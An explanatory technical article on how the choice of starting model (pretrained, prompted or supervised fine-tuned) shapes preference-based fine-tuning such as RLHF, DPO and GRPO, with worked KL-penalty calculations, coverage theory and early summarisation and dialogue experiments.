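# Choosing the starting model for preference-based fine-tuning: pretrained, prompted or fine-tuned on demonstrations

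## What the starting model does in preference-based fine-tuning

Preference-based fine-tuning methods train a language model to give answers that people, or another model standing in for them, prefer. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. All of these methods modify an existing model, called the starting model or, in reinforcement learning, the "initial policy". Developers have three main options. They can use a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large text collections. They can use a prompted model, which is the pretrained model with its weights unchanged, run with instructions or example dialogues before the user's text. Or they can first put the pretrained model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on demonstrations, each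 of which pairs a prompt with an answer worth imitating.

Fine-tuning addresses what *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls an objective mismatch. Pretraining fits a model to the statistics of text, whereas a user has a particular goal, and for many goals nobody can write down a formula to optimise. The paper's example is a request for something funny. SFT trains the model to copy good answers without stating what makes them good. RLHF tries to infer the goal from people's judgements and then optimises for it. Leading models usually go through SFT and then RLHF, so much of the practical argument about starting models concerns whether SFT is necessary and, if so, how much.

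### One question through the pipeline

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?" to show how much answers can differ in style. A pretrained model continues the question as if it were the opening of a document. The continuation may be advice, but it may just as well be more questions, like a list on a web page. In another of Lambert's examples, a pretrained model follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

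If the sleep question comes after a few question-and-answer pairs, formatted as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is an answer. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, though, and after answering, the model may go on to write the user's next question unless the surrounding software stops it.

An SFT model doesn't need such a preamble. Its demonstrations all used the same chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where each speaker begins and ends. Developers usually leave the user's words out of the training loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions. If asked about sleep, it would give a few sentences on regular bedtimes and caffeine, then stop.

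Whichever model the developers choose, they next sample several answers from it. Sampling is random, so one answer might be a single plain sentence and another a plan with headings and bullet points. Labellers compare the answers and pick the one they prefer. The developers train a reward model on these choices, which can score answers that no person has read. In the last stage, the model answers the sleep question and thousands of others again, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The choice of starting model already matters at the sampling step. If half the sampled texts are lists of further questions, the labellers spend their effort separating answers from non-answers, and their comparisons provide little information about which answers are better.

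*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) introduced two of the three starts. It took a method previously used to train agents in Atari games and applied it to GPT-2, a pretrained language model, and also to a version of the model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. OpenAI's InstructGPT made starting from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations standard in 2022. The prompted start seems to have come from Anthropic, where researchers in 2021 and 2022 put example dialogues before the user's text and then trained a model to behave the same way without them, a technique called context distillation.

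### How comparisons change a model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and swapping its final layer for one that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, links those numbers to people's choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

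Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The formula depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) discuss at length in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The zero of the scale therefore has to be set separately. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the pretrained model's own answers had mean zero and variance one. In their set-up, a score of 2 means two standard deviations above the starting model's average.

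Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the model. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF systems, the model answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. Another network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the outcome minus this prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. Once a token's probability has risen to, say, 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote the answer, raising it further does not improve the training objective, and a matching limit applies to decreases. This clipping keeps each update small, but because it measures change from the model of a few steps ago, it does not by itself keep the model close to the starting model.

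Group-based methods drop the value model. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and one earns a reward of 1 while the other seven earn 0. The average is 0.125, so before dividing by the standard deviation, the good answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has −0.125. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which is cruder than PPO's token-by-token estimate, but GRPO doesn't need memory for another large network. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert says GRPO is especially popular for reasoning tasks.

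Direct preference optimisation (DPO), published in 2023, does without both the reward model and the sampling loop. It works straight from a file of comparisons and treats the language model's own probabilities as an implied score:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β·log[new(A)/ref(A)] − β·log[new(B)/ref(B)] ).

Here new(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer A, ref(A) is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Training increases the ratio new(A)/ref(A) for the preferred answer relative to the same ratio for the rejected one. At the first step the two models are normally identical, so both logarithms are zero and the formula predicts 50% for every pair. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry formula and PPO were early design choices that the method does not require,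 and they cite DPO as an example of replacing one of them.

### Four jobs

The starting model is usually one network used for four different jobs. In the simplest version of their experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used a single 774-million-parameter GPT-2 for all four, with some extra training on books for the story-continuation tasks.

By definition, the starting model supplies the initial weights. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, and at first those answers come from the starting model.

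The frozen reference model is normally a copy of the same network. During optimisation the developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which for each answer comes to

β × log[new(answer) / ref(answer)].

If the model in training has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write some answer, that answer loses 2.3β points. Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty preserves variety in the output and keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores can be trusted. In their story tasks, labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent. When the researchers removed the penalty and trained against an automatic sentiment score, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!". With the penalty in place, the best reachable model is a reweighted version of the reference model, so the choice of reference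 affects the result even at the end of training. Lambert reports that many projects that train models to reason have turned the KL penalty off entirely. The starting model then supplies only the initial weights, and no penalty keeps the trained model close to it.

In the classic pipeline, the starting model also writes the answers that people compare. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting fresh comparisons of the model's answers as it trained. The answers can even come from entirely different systems. In the running example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, a person asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred GPT-4's answer to one from Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model. A developer could run DPO on that pair with a starting model that would never have written either answer. Using another model's answers carries a risk, though.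 Ziegler and colleagues collected fresh comparisons because a reward model trained on one model's answers may misjudge those of a very different model. By the same reasoning, if a team gathers comparisons on one checkpoint and then optimises another, its reward model may not work.

The starting model often also provides the initial weights for the reward model, which needs language ability to score text. Current practice usually uses the SFT model for this. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, starting each time from the pretrained weights rather than the partly optimised model. They also tried using one shared network as both reward model and policy, but it overfitted, with at most 60,000 human judgements for the reward model and two million training episodes for the policy. The Bradley-Terry formula does not require the reward model and the policy to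 have the same origin or size.

A team that switches from a pretrained start to an SFT start will often also change the reference model, the source of the compared answers and the model used to initialize the reward model, without saying so. Any of these four changes could cause a difference in the final results. The cleanest comparison changes only the initial weights, but this is awkward with a KL penalty, because a model that starts away from its reference is penalized from the first step.

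### Human preferences and checkable answers

So far, we have assumed that the reward comes from human judgement. A checkable reward instead comes from a test that gives 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, or if a program passes its unit tests, and 0 otherwise. Training with such rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term introduced in 2024 with Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The algorithms are largely the same, including PPO and GRPO, but the sleep question has no such test.

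The two kinds of reward can rank the same pair of answers differently. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush and then ran on about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline for a gambling law and a calendar note for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained from the same model, replied in two sentences and stopped. Both answers would pass a test for the right name, but few people would call them equally good, and SFT teaches most of what separates them. A finding that SFT adds little before training on mathematics may therefore not apply to assistants.

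The rewards also differ in reliability. Human comparisons are noisy. When labellers in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four texts, two labellers picked the same one 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers themselves agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. A reward model trained on such data only estimates human preferences, and its estimates get worse as the model being trained moves away from the answers that people saw. A correct sum remains correct however strange the text around it, which is one reason why dropping the KL penalty is more defensible when the reward is a test of correctness. A starting model that must change a lot to become useful is therefore a bigger risk with a reward model than with a test.

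A very weak starting model may instead do better with a reward model than with a pass/fail test. If none of its answers passes the test, every reward is zero and GRPO has no signal to learn from. A reward model still scores some bad answers above others, so training can begin. Results on checkable tasks could therefore overstate the need for a strong starting model as easily as understate it, and there is no general way to correct for this.

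A score can be automatic without reliably checking what the developer wants. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model to write cheerful continuations by optimising a sentiment classifier's output, and another from human choices. Labellers preferred the text from the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases. The classifier was a poor stand-in for human taste, whereas a unit test measures all or most of what the developer wants.

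Current recipes mix preference rewards with checkable rewards, in varying order. Lambert describes several in *Training Overview*, a chapter from the web edition of his book. Tülu 3 was trained with SFT on about a million examples, then preference optimisation on about a million comparisons, and finally a short run with checkable rewards on some 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had a long reinforcement learning run on checkable problems early in its training. Its developers then fine-tuned on around 800,000 examples, mostly sampled from the resulting checkpoint, before a final stage that combined checkable rewards with human-preference reward models. Several developers in 2026 train specialist models, nine in the case of Kimi K3, and distil them into one. In a pipeline like R1's, the "SFT model" that preference training starts from already carries the effects of reinforcement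 learning on mathematics and code, unlike the SFT model of 2022.

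## How the starting model limits what preference optimisation can reach

The starting model limits preference optimisation in two ways. If developers use a KL penalty, the reference model, usually a copy of the starting model, determines which distribution of answers is best, and longer training cannot improve on that distribution. The initial weights also affect whether training reaches it, because training uses only answers the model generates. The first limit follows from a short calculation that is the same for human preferences and checkable rewards.

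### The best model under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to answer y, and r(y) the reward. Training looks for the new model with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(new, ref),

where KL(new, ref) is the average of log[new(y)/ref(y)] over the answers that the new model writes. Now define

best(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

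where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[best(y)/ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward cancels the ref(y) terms and turns the objective into

β log Z − β × KL(new, best).

The first term does not depend on the new model. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when the new model equals best(y). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. The result does not depend on the algorithm. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that PPO and GRPO follow approximate gradients of this objective, while DPO fits the model to the optimum directly.

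For any two answers, Z cancels:

best(A)/best(B) = ref(A)/ref(B) × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β).

Training therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β. If ref(A) is zero, best(A) is zero too, however high the reward. Exact zeros are unusual, since a language model gives every token some probability, but very small probabilities cause much the same trouble. Suppose an answer has one chance in a million, and its reward is 2 points above that of everything else. To bring it to 50%, developers would have to lower β to about 0.14, and the trained model would end up 6.2 nats from the reference. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. At one nat, the trained model makes its own answers typically 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does.)

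With a checkable reward of 1 or 0, the formula of Matrenok and colleagues implies that training multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which is 148 at β = 0.2. A problem that the reference model solves 20% of the time would then be solved 97% of the time after training. A success rate of 1% would rise to 60%, and one of 0.01% would rise to only 1.5%.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence and the best model is the posterior. A small β makes the evidence strong. On this reading, SFT before preference optimisation changes the prior. They also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and either step can go wrong without the other. They concede that the Bayesian view so far gives little help in setting hyperparameters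 such as β.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose every answer to some prompt is good, plain or bad, with rewards of 2, 0 and −1. A pretrained model gives 1% good answers, 19% plain ones and 80% bad ones. At β = 1, multiplying each share by e raised to its reward gives weights of 0.01 × e² = 0.074, 0.19 × 1 = 0.19 and 0.80 × e⁻¹ = 0.294. These add up to 0.558, so the best reachable model gives good answers 0.074/0.558, or 13%, of the time. With the same rewards and β, an SFT model that starts at 20%, 70% and 10% can reach 67%.

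| Reference model | β | Good | Plain | Bad | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | before training | 1% | 19% | 80% | 0 |
| Pretrained | 1 | 13.2% | 34.0% | 52.7% | 0.3 nats |
| Pretrained | 0.5 | 64.7% | 22.5% | 12.8% | 2.5 nats |
| SFT | before training | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0 |
| SFT | 1 | 66.7% | 31.6% | 1.7% | 0.5 nats |
| SFT | 0.5 | 93.9% | 6.0% | 0.1% | 1.3 nats |

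At β = 1, optimisation from the pretrained model leaves more bad answers than good ones. Halving β raises the share of good answers to about what optimisation from the SFT model reaches at β = 1, but with five times the KL divergence. Starting from the pretrained model is therefore riskier with a learned reward model, whose scores become less reliable as the policy moves further from its starting point.

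The SFT start appears to need little KL partly because the penalty excludes the distance that SFT has already covered. The SFT model in the example is 1.3 nats from the pretrained model before preference optimisation begins. At β = 1 it ends 2.9 nats from the pretrained model but only 0.5 from the SFT reference, and the penalty counts only the 0.5. KL figures from runs with different reference models are therefore not comparable. If a team started from the SFT weights but kept the pretrained model as the reference, the best reachable model would be the one in the pretrained rows, and SFT would only help the optimiser find it.

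### When SFT makes the best answer rarer

SFT can also hurt. Suppose there is a fourth kind of answer, an excellent one with a reward of 4. The pretrained model writes it once in 1,000 attempts, but the SFT model writes it only once in 100,000 because no demonstration looked like it. In both models, its probability is taken from the bad answers' share, and the other answers' probabilities stay the same.

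At β = 1 the SFT start still does much better, with an average reward of 1.3 against 0.1 for the pretrained start. At β = 0.5 the pretrained start does better, ending with 78% excellent answers and an average reward of 3.4, while the SFT start ends with 94% good answers, 0.3% excellent ones and an average reward of 1.9. The two starts do equally well near β = 0.69. With the SFT start, β must fall to about 0.2 before the excellent answer becomes more likely than the good one.

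Reaching this result from the pretrained model requires a KL divergence of 5.4 nats. A team optimising a learned reward model would have good reason to distrust a score of 4 so far from the reference, but less reason if the reward were a set of unit tests. If SFT does make the best answers much rarer, pretrained models should therefore be the better starting point more often with checkable rewards than with human preferences.

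Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, explain how SFT could do so. At each position in a demonstration, standard SFT trains towards a target that gives the demonstrated token probability 1 and every other token 0. They show that this is an extreme case of the formula above, with a reward of 1 for the demonstrated token and β approaching zero. If later training uses such a collapsed model as the reference for its KL penalty, any other answer incurs a very large penalty. Their alternative multiplies the demonstrated token's odds by a fixed factor and keeps the other tokens' probabilities in the same proportions. With a factor of 20, a token that the pretrained model gave 10% rises to 69%, and every other token falls to about a third of its old probability.

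Real SFT usually stops well short of the extreme case and often uses many different demonstrations, so the argument describes a tendency. Zhao and colleagues did find an effect on tasks with checkable answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.6% on six mathematics and coding benchmarks after SFT with their method and then GRPO on mathematics problems, 4.5 points more than with standard SFT. The SFT stage ran for six epochs, which probably made the collapse worse than a shorter one would have.

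The training objective can partly offset a low starting probability. Ordinary training gives equal weight to a rise from 0% to 10% on a hard problem and a rise from 90% to 100% on an easy one. Matrenok and colleagues derive the optimum for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It has the same form as before, but with a weaker effective penalty on hard problems and a stronger one on easy problems. With β = 0.5, if the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal success rate is 7% under the ordinary objective and about 20% under pass@8. If the reference model solves a problem 80% of the time, the optimum is 97% under the ordinary objective and almost unchanged from 80% under pass@8. These figures are for checkable rewards. An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero under either objective.

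### What the model never samples

Training may not find these optima, because reinforcement learning has to estimate from samples which answers deserve more probability. If each answer is good with probability p, a group of eight contains at least one good answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This probability is 7.7% for p = 1% and 83% for p = 20%. The excellent answer in the example appears in one group out of 125 when training starts from the pretrained model, and in one out of 12,500 when it starts from the SFT model.

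Group-based algorithms such as GRPO learn only from differences in reward within a group of answers, so a group without a good answer may contribute nothing to training. Ignoring groups with equal rewards loses no useful information. Probabilities must add up to one, so no change of weights can make all answers more probable, and rewarding them all equally gives an average gradient of zero even if the algorithm doesn't subtract the group average. If the reward includes a KL penalty, equally scored answers can still have different penalties once the model has moved away from the reference, and such a group then only pulls the model back towards it.

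The type of reward affects how often a group of answers gives no training signal. Under a test that passes only good answers, 92% of the groups from the pretrained model contain no success. A reward model that also distinguishes plain answers from bad ones gives a signal in 83% of groups, since all eight answers are bad in only 17%. A test also gives no signal when all eight answers pass, which happens in 66% of groups for a very strong starting model with a 95% pass rate.

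Even with unlimited samples, rare answers gain probability slowly. In the simplest case, where each kind of answer has its own adjustable score, the expected gradient on that score is p × (reward − average reward), where p is the model's current probability of giving that kind of answer. For the good answer, the gradient is 0.028 when training starts from the pretrained model and 0.34 when it starts from the SFT model, twelve times as much.

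Real networks share weights between answers, so training on one answer also changes the probability of others, including some that the model has never sampled. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three equally likely answers that have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose labellers prefer the second answer to the first. Training then shifts weight from the first feature to the second, and the third answer gains the most probability although nobody has compared it with the others. The probabilities might go from a third each to 9%, 24% and 67%. This is good generalisation if the third answer is the best one, but harmful if it is a bad one. Sharing weights therefore loosens the sampling limit, but developers do not control which unsampled answers become more likely.

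### Coverage

Theorists study these limits in terms of coverage, which is how much probability the starting model gives to the answers one wants. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio best(y)/ref(y) over all prompts and answers. A lower coefficient means better coverage, and it cannot exceed exp(R/β), where R is the range of the rewards. In the example with three kinds of answer, the coefficient at β = 1 is 13 for the pretrained start and 3.3 for the SFT start. At β = 0.5, it rises to 65 for the pretrained start.

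Their analysis separately counts the rewards that an algorithm asks for and the answers that it draws from a model. They assume that the optimal model belongs to a simple family, equivalent to training only the last layer of a network. In this setting, a learner can find a near-optimal model with a moderate number of rewards even if coverage is poor, provided it explores actively rather than waiting for good answers to turn up. However, when the family has enough adjustable parameters, the number of answers that any algorithm must draw grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling exponential in 1/β, unless the algorithm asks for rewards on a large fraction of all possible answers.

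In the proof, one high-reward answer is hidden among many others. The algorithm can find it by trying the models in the family one by one, which takes exponentially many attempts as the number of parameters grows, or by sampling from the starting model until the answer appears. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose computation grows only polynomially with the coefficient. Its first phase draws many answers but requests rewards only for pairs that differ in a way that earlier pairs did not cover. Its second phase requests rewards in every round, but the bound on the total number of rewards does not depend on the coefficient, so more sampling need not require more labelling.

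If this carried over to real systems, a team with expensive human labels could make up for a weak starting model with more computation. It is very uncertain whether it would, because the lower bound describes a worst case and the results are theorems without experiments on language models. PPO and online DPO, in which the model keeps producing new pairs for comparison, also don't explore in the required way. For online DPO, even the number of rewards needed can grow with the coverage coefficient. The theory applies to rewards from people or from tests, and Foster and colleagues say that their main algorithm extends to comparisons.

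A single badly covered answer can determine the largest ratio. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a less strict measure, the probability that an answer drawn from a target distribution is at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. They prove that best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, falls short of the target's success rate by roughly this probability when the number of samples is proportional to N. Suppose the target always gives the good answer from the example, counted as a single answer. The ratio is then 100 for the pretrained start and 5 for the SFT start, so eight samples are enough to cover the target only from the SFT start, while a few hundred are enough from either.

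Chen and colleagues use coverage to explain why the loss that developers watch in pretraining and SFT can mislead them about a starting model. That loss tracks the average log ratio between the data's probabilities and the model's, whereas best-of-N depends on how often the ratio is very large. If a training set happens to omit a rare answer, a model that gives this answer zero probability has an infinite KL divergence from the true distribution, but it fails only in the few cases where the rare answer is needed. By contrast, when the researchers trained models on a graph-reasoning task with checkable answers, the KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best one to sample from.

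Chen and colleagues' proofs assume pass/fail rewards, training data that already contain good answers to the task, and the same mix of prompts in both stages. Best-of-N is also only a stand-in for reinforcement learning, and they say the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to work remain unclear. For mathematics, their measure may be stricter than necessary, since it requires the model to cover whole solutions when a correct final answer would be enough.

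Preference data need coverage too, and offline methods need more of it than online methods. Song and colleagues compare DPO on a fixed set of comparisons with online reinforcement learning, which scores fresh answers from the model. They assume that the answers in the fixed set came from the reference model. To guarantee a good result, DPO needs the reference model to give reasonable probability to every answer that any model might produce. Online reinforcement learning needs this only for answers from models within a limited KL divergence of the reference.

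DPO applies its penalty only to the answers in the preference data. Suppose there are three possible answers and the reference model writes only the first two. DPO might fit the comparisons almost perfectly but set the implied scores of those two answers slightly too low. The remaining probability then goes to the third answer, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. Online training would sample the third answer and penalise it. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores stay between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence of the optimised model cannot exceed 2R′/β.

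They tested the idea with HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on freshly sampled answers to DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, with training comparisons from people and GPT-4 as the judge, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO, compared with 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference was 49 nats instead of 69. A 1.4-billion-parameter model gained about four points. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO. These results support the idea that it matters which answers the penalty is computed on. However, all the summarisation runs started from SFT models, so they cannot show how much worse DPO would do from a pretrained model. The theory suggests that it would do worse if the answers people compare make up only a small part of what the pretrained model writes.

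### A strong start and simpler algorithms

A good starting model may also allow a simpler algorithm than PPO, which uses a value model and clipping because reinforcement learning from random weights is unstable. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that preference optimisation rarely has this instability. After pretraining and SFT, and given a prompt, a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradients vary less between samples and an update is less likely to wreck the model.

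"Back to Basics: Revisiting REINFORCE Style Optimization for Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs" tests the components of PPO on human-preference data for summaries and for helpful and harmless dialogue. PPO's value model reduces noise in the gradient but adds bias when its predictions are wrong, and a setting called λ controls the trade-off. Rewards were highest at λ = 1, where noise is greatest and bias is least, and fell steadily as λ decreased. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did no harm. Basic policy-gradient training, which raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points of win rate across combinations of model and dataset. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a group-based algorithm similar to GRPO, also beat PPO and DPO.

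The evidence that the starting model keeps the updates stable is indirect. These experiments compare algorithms rather than starting models, and Ahmadian and colleagues point to earlier work in which the simple method failed from random or weak starting points. They also attribute the stability to pretraining, so their argument does not show that a pretrained model without SFT would need PPO. The concentration of probability that keeps the updates stable also makes unusual answers rare, so training may still be unlikely to find an excellent answer even when the starting model is easy to optimise.

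### Without the penalty

Without the KL penalty, which some recent recipes for checkable rewards leave out, the reference model disappears from the formula. Korbak and colleagues show that the best model under a plain reward objective puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In the worked example, the optimum for both starts is to give the excellent answer every time. The starting model no longer limits what is optimal, but the sampling limit remains, and it can tighten during training as the model concentrates on the good answers it found first.

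The starting model can also affect which answers training favours among those that earn the same reward. For example, a mathematics problem may have many correct solutions that all score 1. With any penalty for moving away from the reference model, however small, the optimum keeps these solutions in the same proportions as the reference model. Any mixture of correct solutions is optimal without the penalty, but training still tends to favour those that were already common in the starting model, because the size of the update for each answer is proportional to its current probability.

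In practice, training stops long before it reaches such an optimum. The number of steps, the learning rate and clipping all limit how far the model moves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a report on the risks of language models, notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen KL divergence. It cites a finding that, at the same divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score but not the true reward. If so, stopping early without the penalty may give a team much of the same protection. Ahmadian and colleagues, however, call the penalty crucial when training on human preferences, because optimising a reward model without it makes the text less coherent.

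## Starting from the pretrained model without adaptation

The simplest option is to run preference optimisation directly on the pretrained model. This saves the cost of demonstrations and avoids the loss of rare, excellent answers that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can cause. But a pretrained model may not answer at all, so developers need another way to get recognisable answers from it. Early attempts to start from the pretrained model optimised human preferences. The best-known runs of this kind since 2025 used tasks with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about training assistants.

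### Getting answers from a model that continues text

Ziegler and colleagues started from the raw model only in their summarisation experiments, where they used most of the necessary tricks. They cut news articles and Reddit posts to at most 500 tokens, added "TL;DR:" at the end, and had the model write up to 75 tokens. Reddit users write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a summary of their own post, so a summary is a likely continuation even for a model that was never trained on instructions.

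The researchers also needed a stopping rule, so they ended each summary at a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens. When they collected samples for labellers, they discarded any summary without such a break and drew another. During reinforcement learning, they instead gave such summaries a fixed score of −1, because the reward model had been trained only on summaries that ended properly and its score for an unfinished one would have meant little.

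The penalty for failing to stop was mild. If the normalised scores of the pretrained model's answers roughly followed a bell curve, about one in six properly finished summaries would have scored below −1, a lower reward than the model would have received for failing to stop.

Ziegler and colleagues also lowered the sampling temperature, to 0.7 for Reddit posts and 0.5 for news. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidates for the next token have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. A lower temperature makes the text more coherent, but it also makes unusual answers rarer and therefore harder to reinforce. The researchers built the temperature into the model by dividing its raw token scores by T, so reinforcement learning started from a sharper version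 of GPT-2 with the same learned weights.

Labellers first compared summaries from the pretrained model, then summaries from the model as it trained. The schedule placed three-quarters of the later labels in the first half of the run, when the model was changing fastest.

### The first direct comparison

Ziegler and colleagues also ran the same optimisation from an SFT model, in what seems to be the first direct comparison of the two starting points on human preferences. To get the SFT model, they trained GPT-2 for one epoch on each dataset's human-written summaries. Both runs then used 60,000 human labels. Three labellers judged the summaries of each of 1,024 texts per dataset, and the majority decided which was better. The model that started from the pretrained weights won on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles.

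The model trained from the pretrained start also beat the human-written summaries with labellers, on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. A model with 774 million parameters was unlikely to be that much better than people at summarising, and its outputs were mostly copied. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news, compared with 6% and 30% for the model that started from SFT. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the pretrained-start model's summaries on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles, and to the SFT-start model's summaries on 75% and 85%.

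Two other measures, ROUGE and accuracy, gave conflicting rankings. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with the human-written one, and the table gives the average of three versions of the score. To measure accuracy, the researchers themselves checked 30 summaries per dataset for statements that the source did not support.

| Model | ROUGE, Reddit | ROUGE, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
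|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 10.6 | 20.6 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| SFT only | 11.9 | 31.1 | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Pretrained, then preferences | 11.2 | 28.7 | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| SFT, then preferences | 12.5 | 31.6 | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Starting from the SFT model gave higher ROUGE scores on both datasets. Models that started from the pretrained model scored lower than even SFT alone, although SFT had the advantage of training on the kind of summary that ROUGE rewards. They were far more accurate, however, because they copied sentences from the article, and copied sentences usually stay true. The models trained with SFT paraphrased, and they often swapped names or merged sentences in ways that made them false.

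Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The pretrained model sometimes copied, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced copying. This does not explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. The other explanation is that labellers could work quickly by mainly checking for copying, and the researchers failed to notice because labels arrived throughout training, which made quality control difficult.

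On either explanation, the 80% reflects the labelling more than the starting models. The same workforce labelled the data for training and evaluation, so a model that had learned the labellers' shortcuts would also win the test. SFT had trained the other model to imitate summaries that these labellers disliked, and it probably made copying rarer before preference optimisation began. If the instructions had required a summary in new words, the ranking might have been reversed.

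The comparison is also noisy. Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary considerably, and on Reddit posts the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. An 80 to 20 gap is too large to dismiss as noise, but it comes from one pair of runs per dataset. The starting weights were probably not the only difference either, because their method also uses the same network for the starting model's other three jobs.

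The experiment shows that preference optimisation can work from a raw pretrained model on a narrow task. The fine-tuned model beat the pretrained one on 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles. The number of accurate summaries rose from 6 in 30 to 26 for Reddit posts and 29 for news articles.

### A failed run on open-ended dialogue

An assistant has to answer many kinds of requests, and no short suffix makes a good answer likely for all of them. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tried PPO on a 7-billion-parameter pretrained model, a version of Meta's LLaMA with extra pretraining on Chinese text. Their reward model was trained on human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. After PPO, the model lost much of its ability to produce normal language, and its answers earned lower rewards than those of the model that had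 SFT first. They concluded that a supervised model is "indispensable" for RLHF.

One failed configuration is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. Zheng and colleagues show the failure in training curves but report no win rate for it. They developed their version of PPO on models that had already been through SFT, so its settings may have been poorly suited to a pretrained model. Their usual penalty also measures distance from the SFT model, which would put a pretrained model at a disadvantage from the first step. The SFT model had unusually extensive training, with two epochs on a million instruction examples, so the result doesn't show whether a few thousand demonstrations or a good template would have been enough.

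Still, it is the more relevant of the two results for anyone building an assistant. GPT-2 already wrote summaries and only had to learn to produce the better ones more often. A pretrained model in a dialogue also has to learn to answer, stay in its role and stop, all from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers for a different purpose. A low score does not show which of these went wrong.

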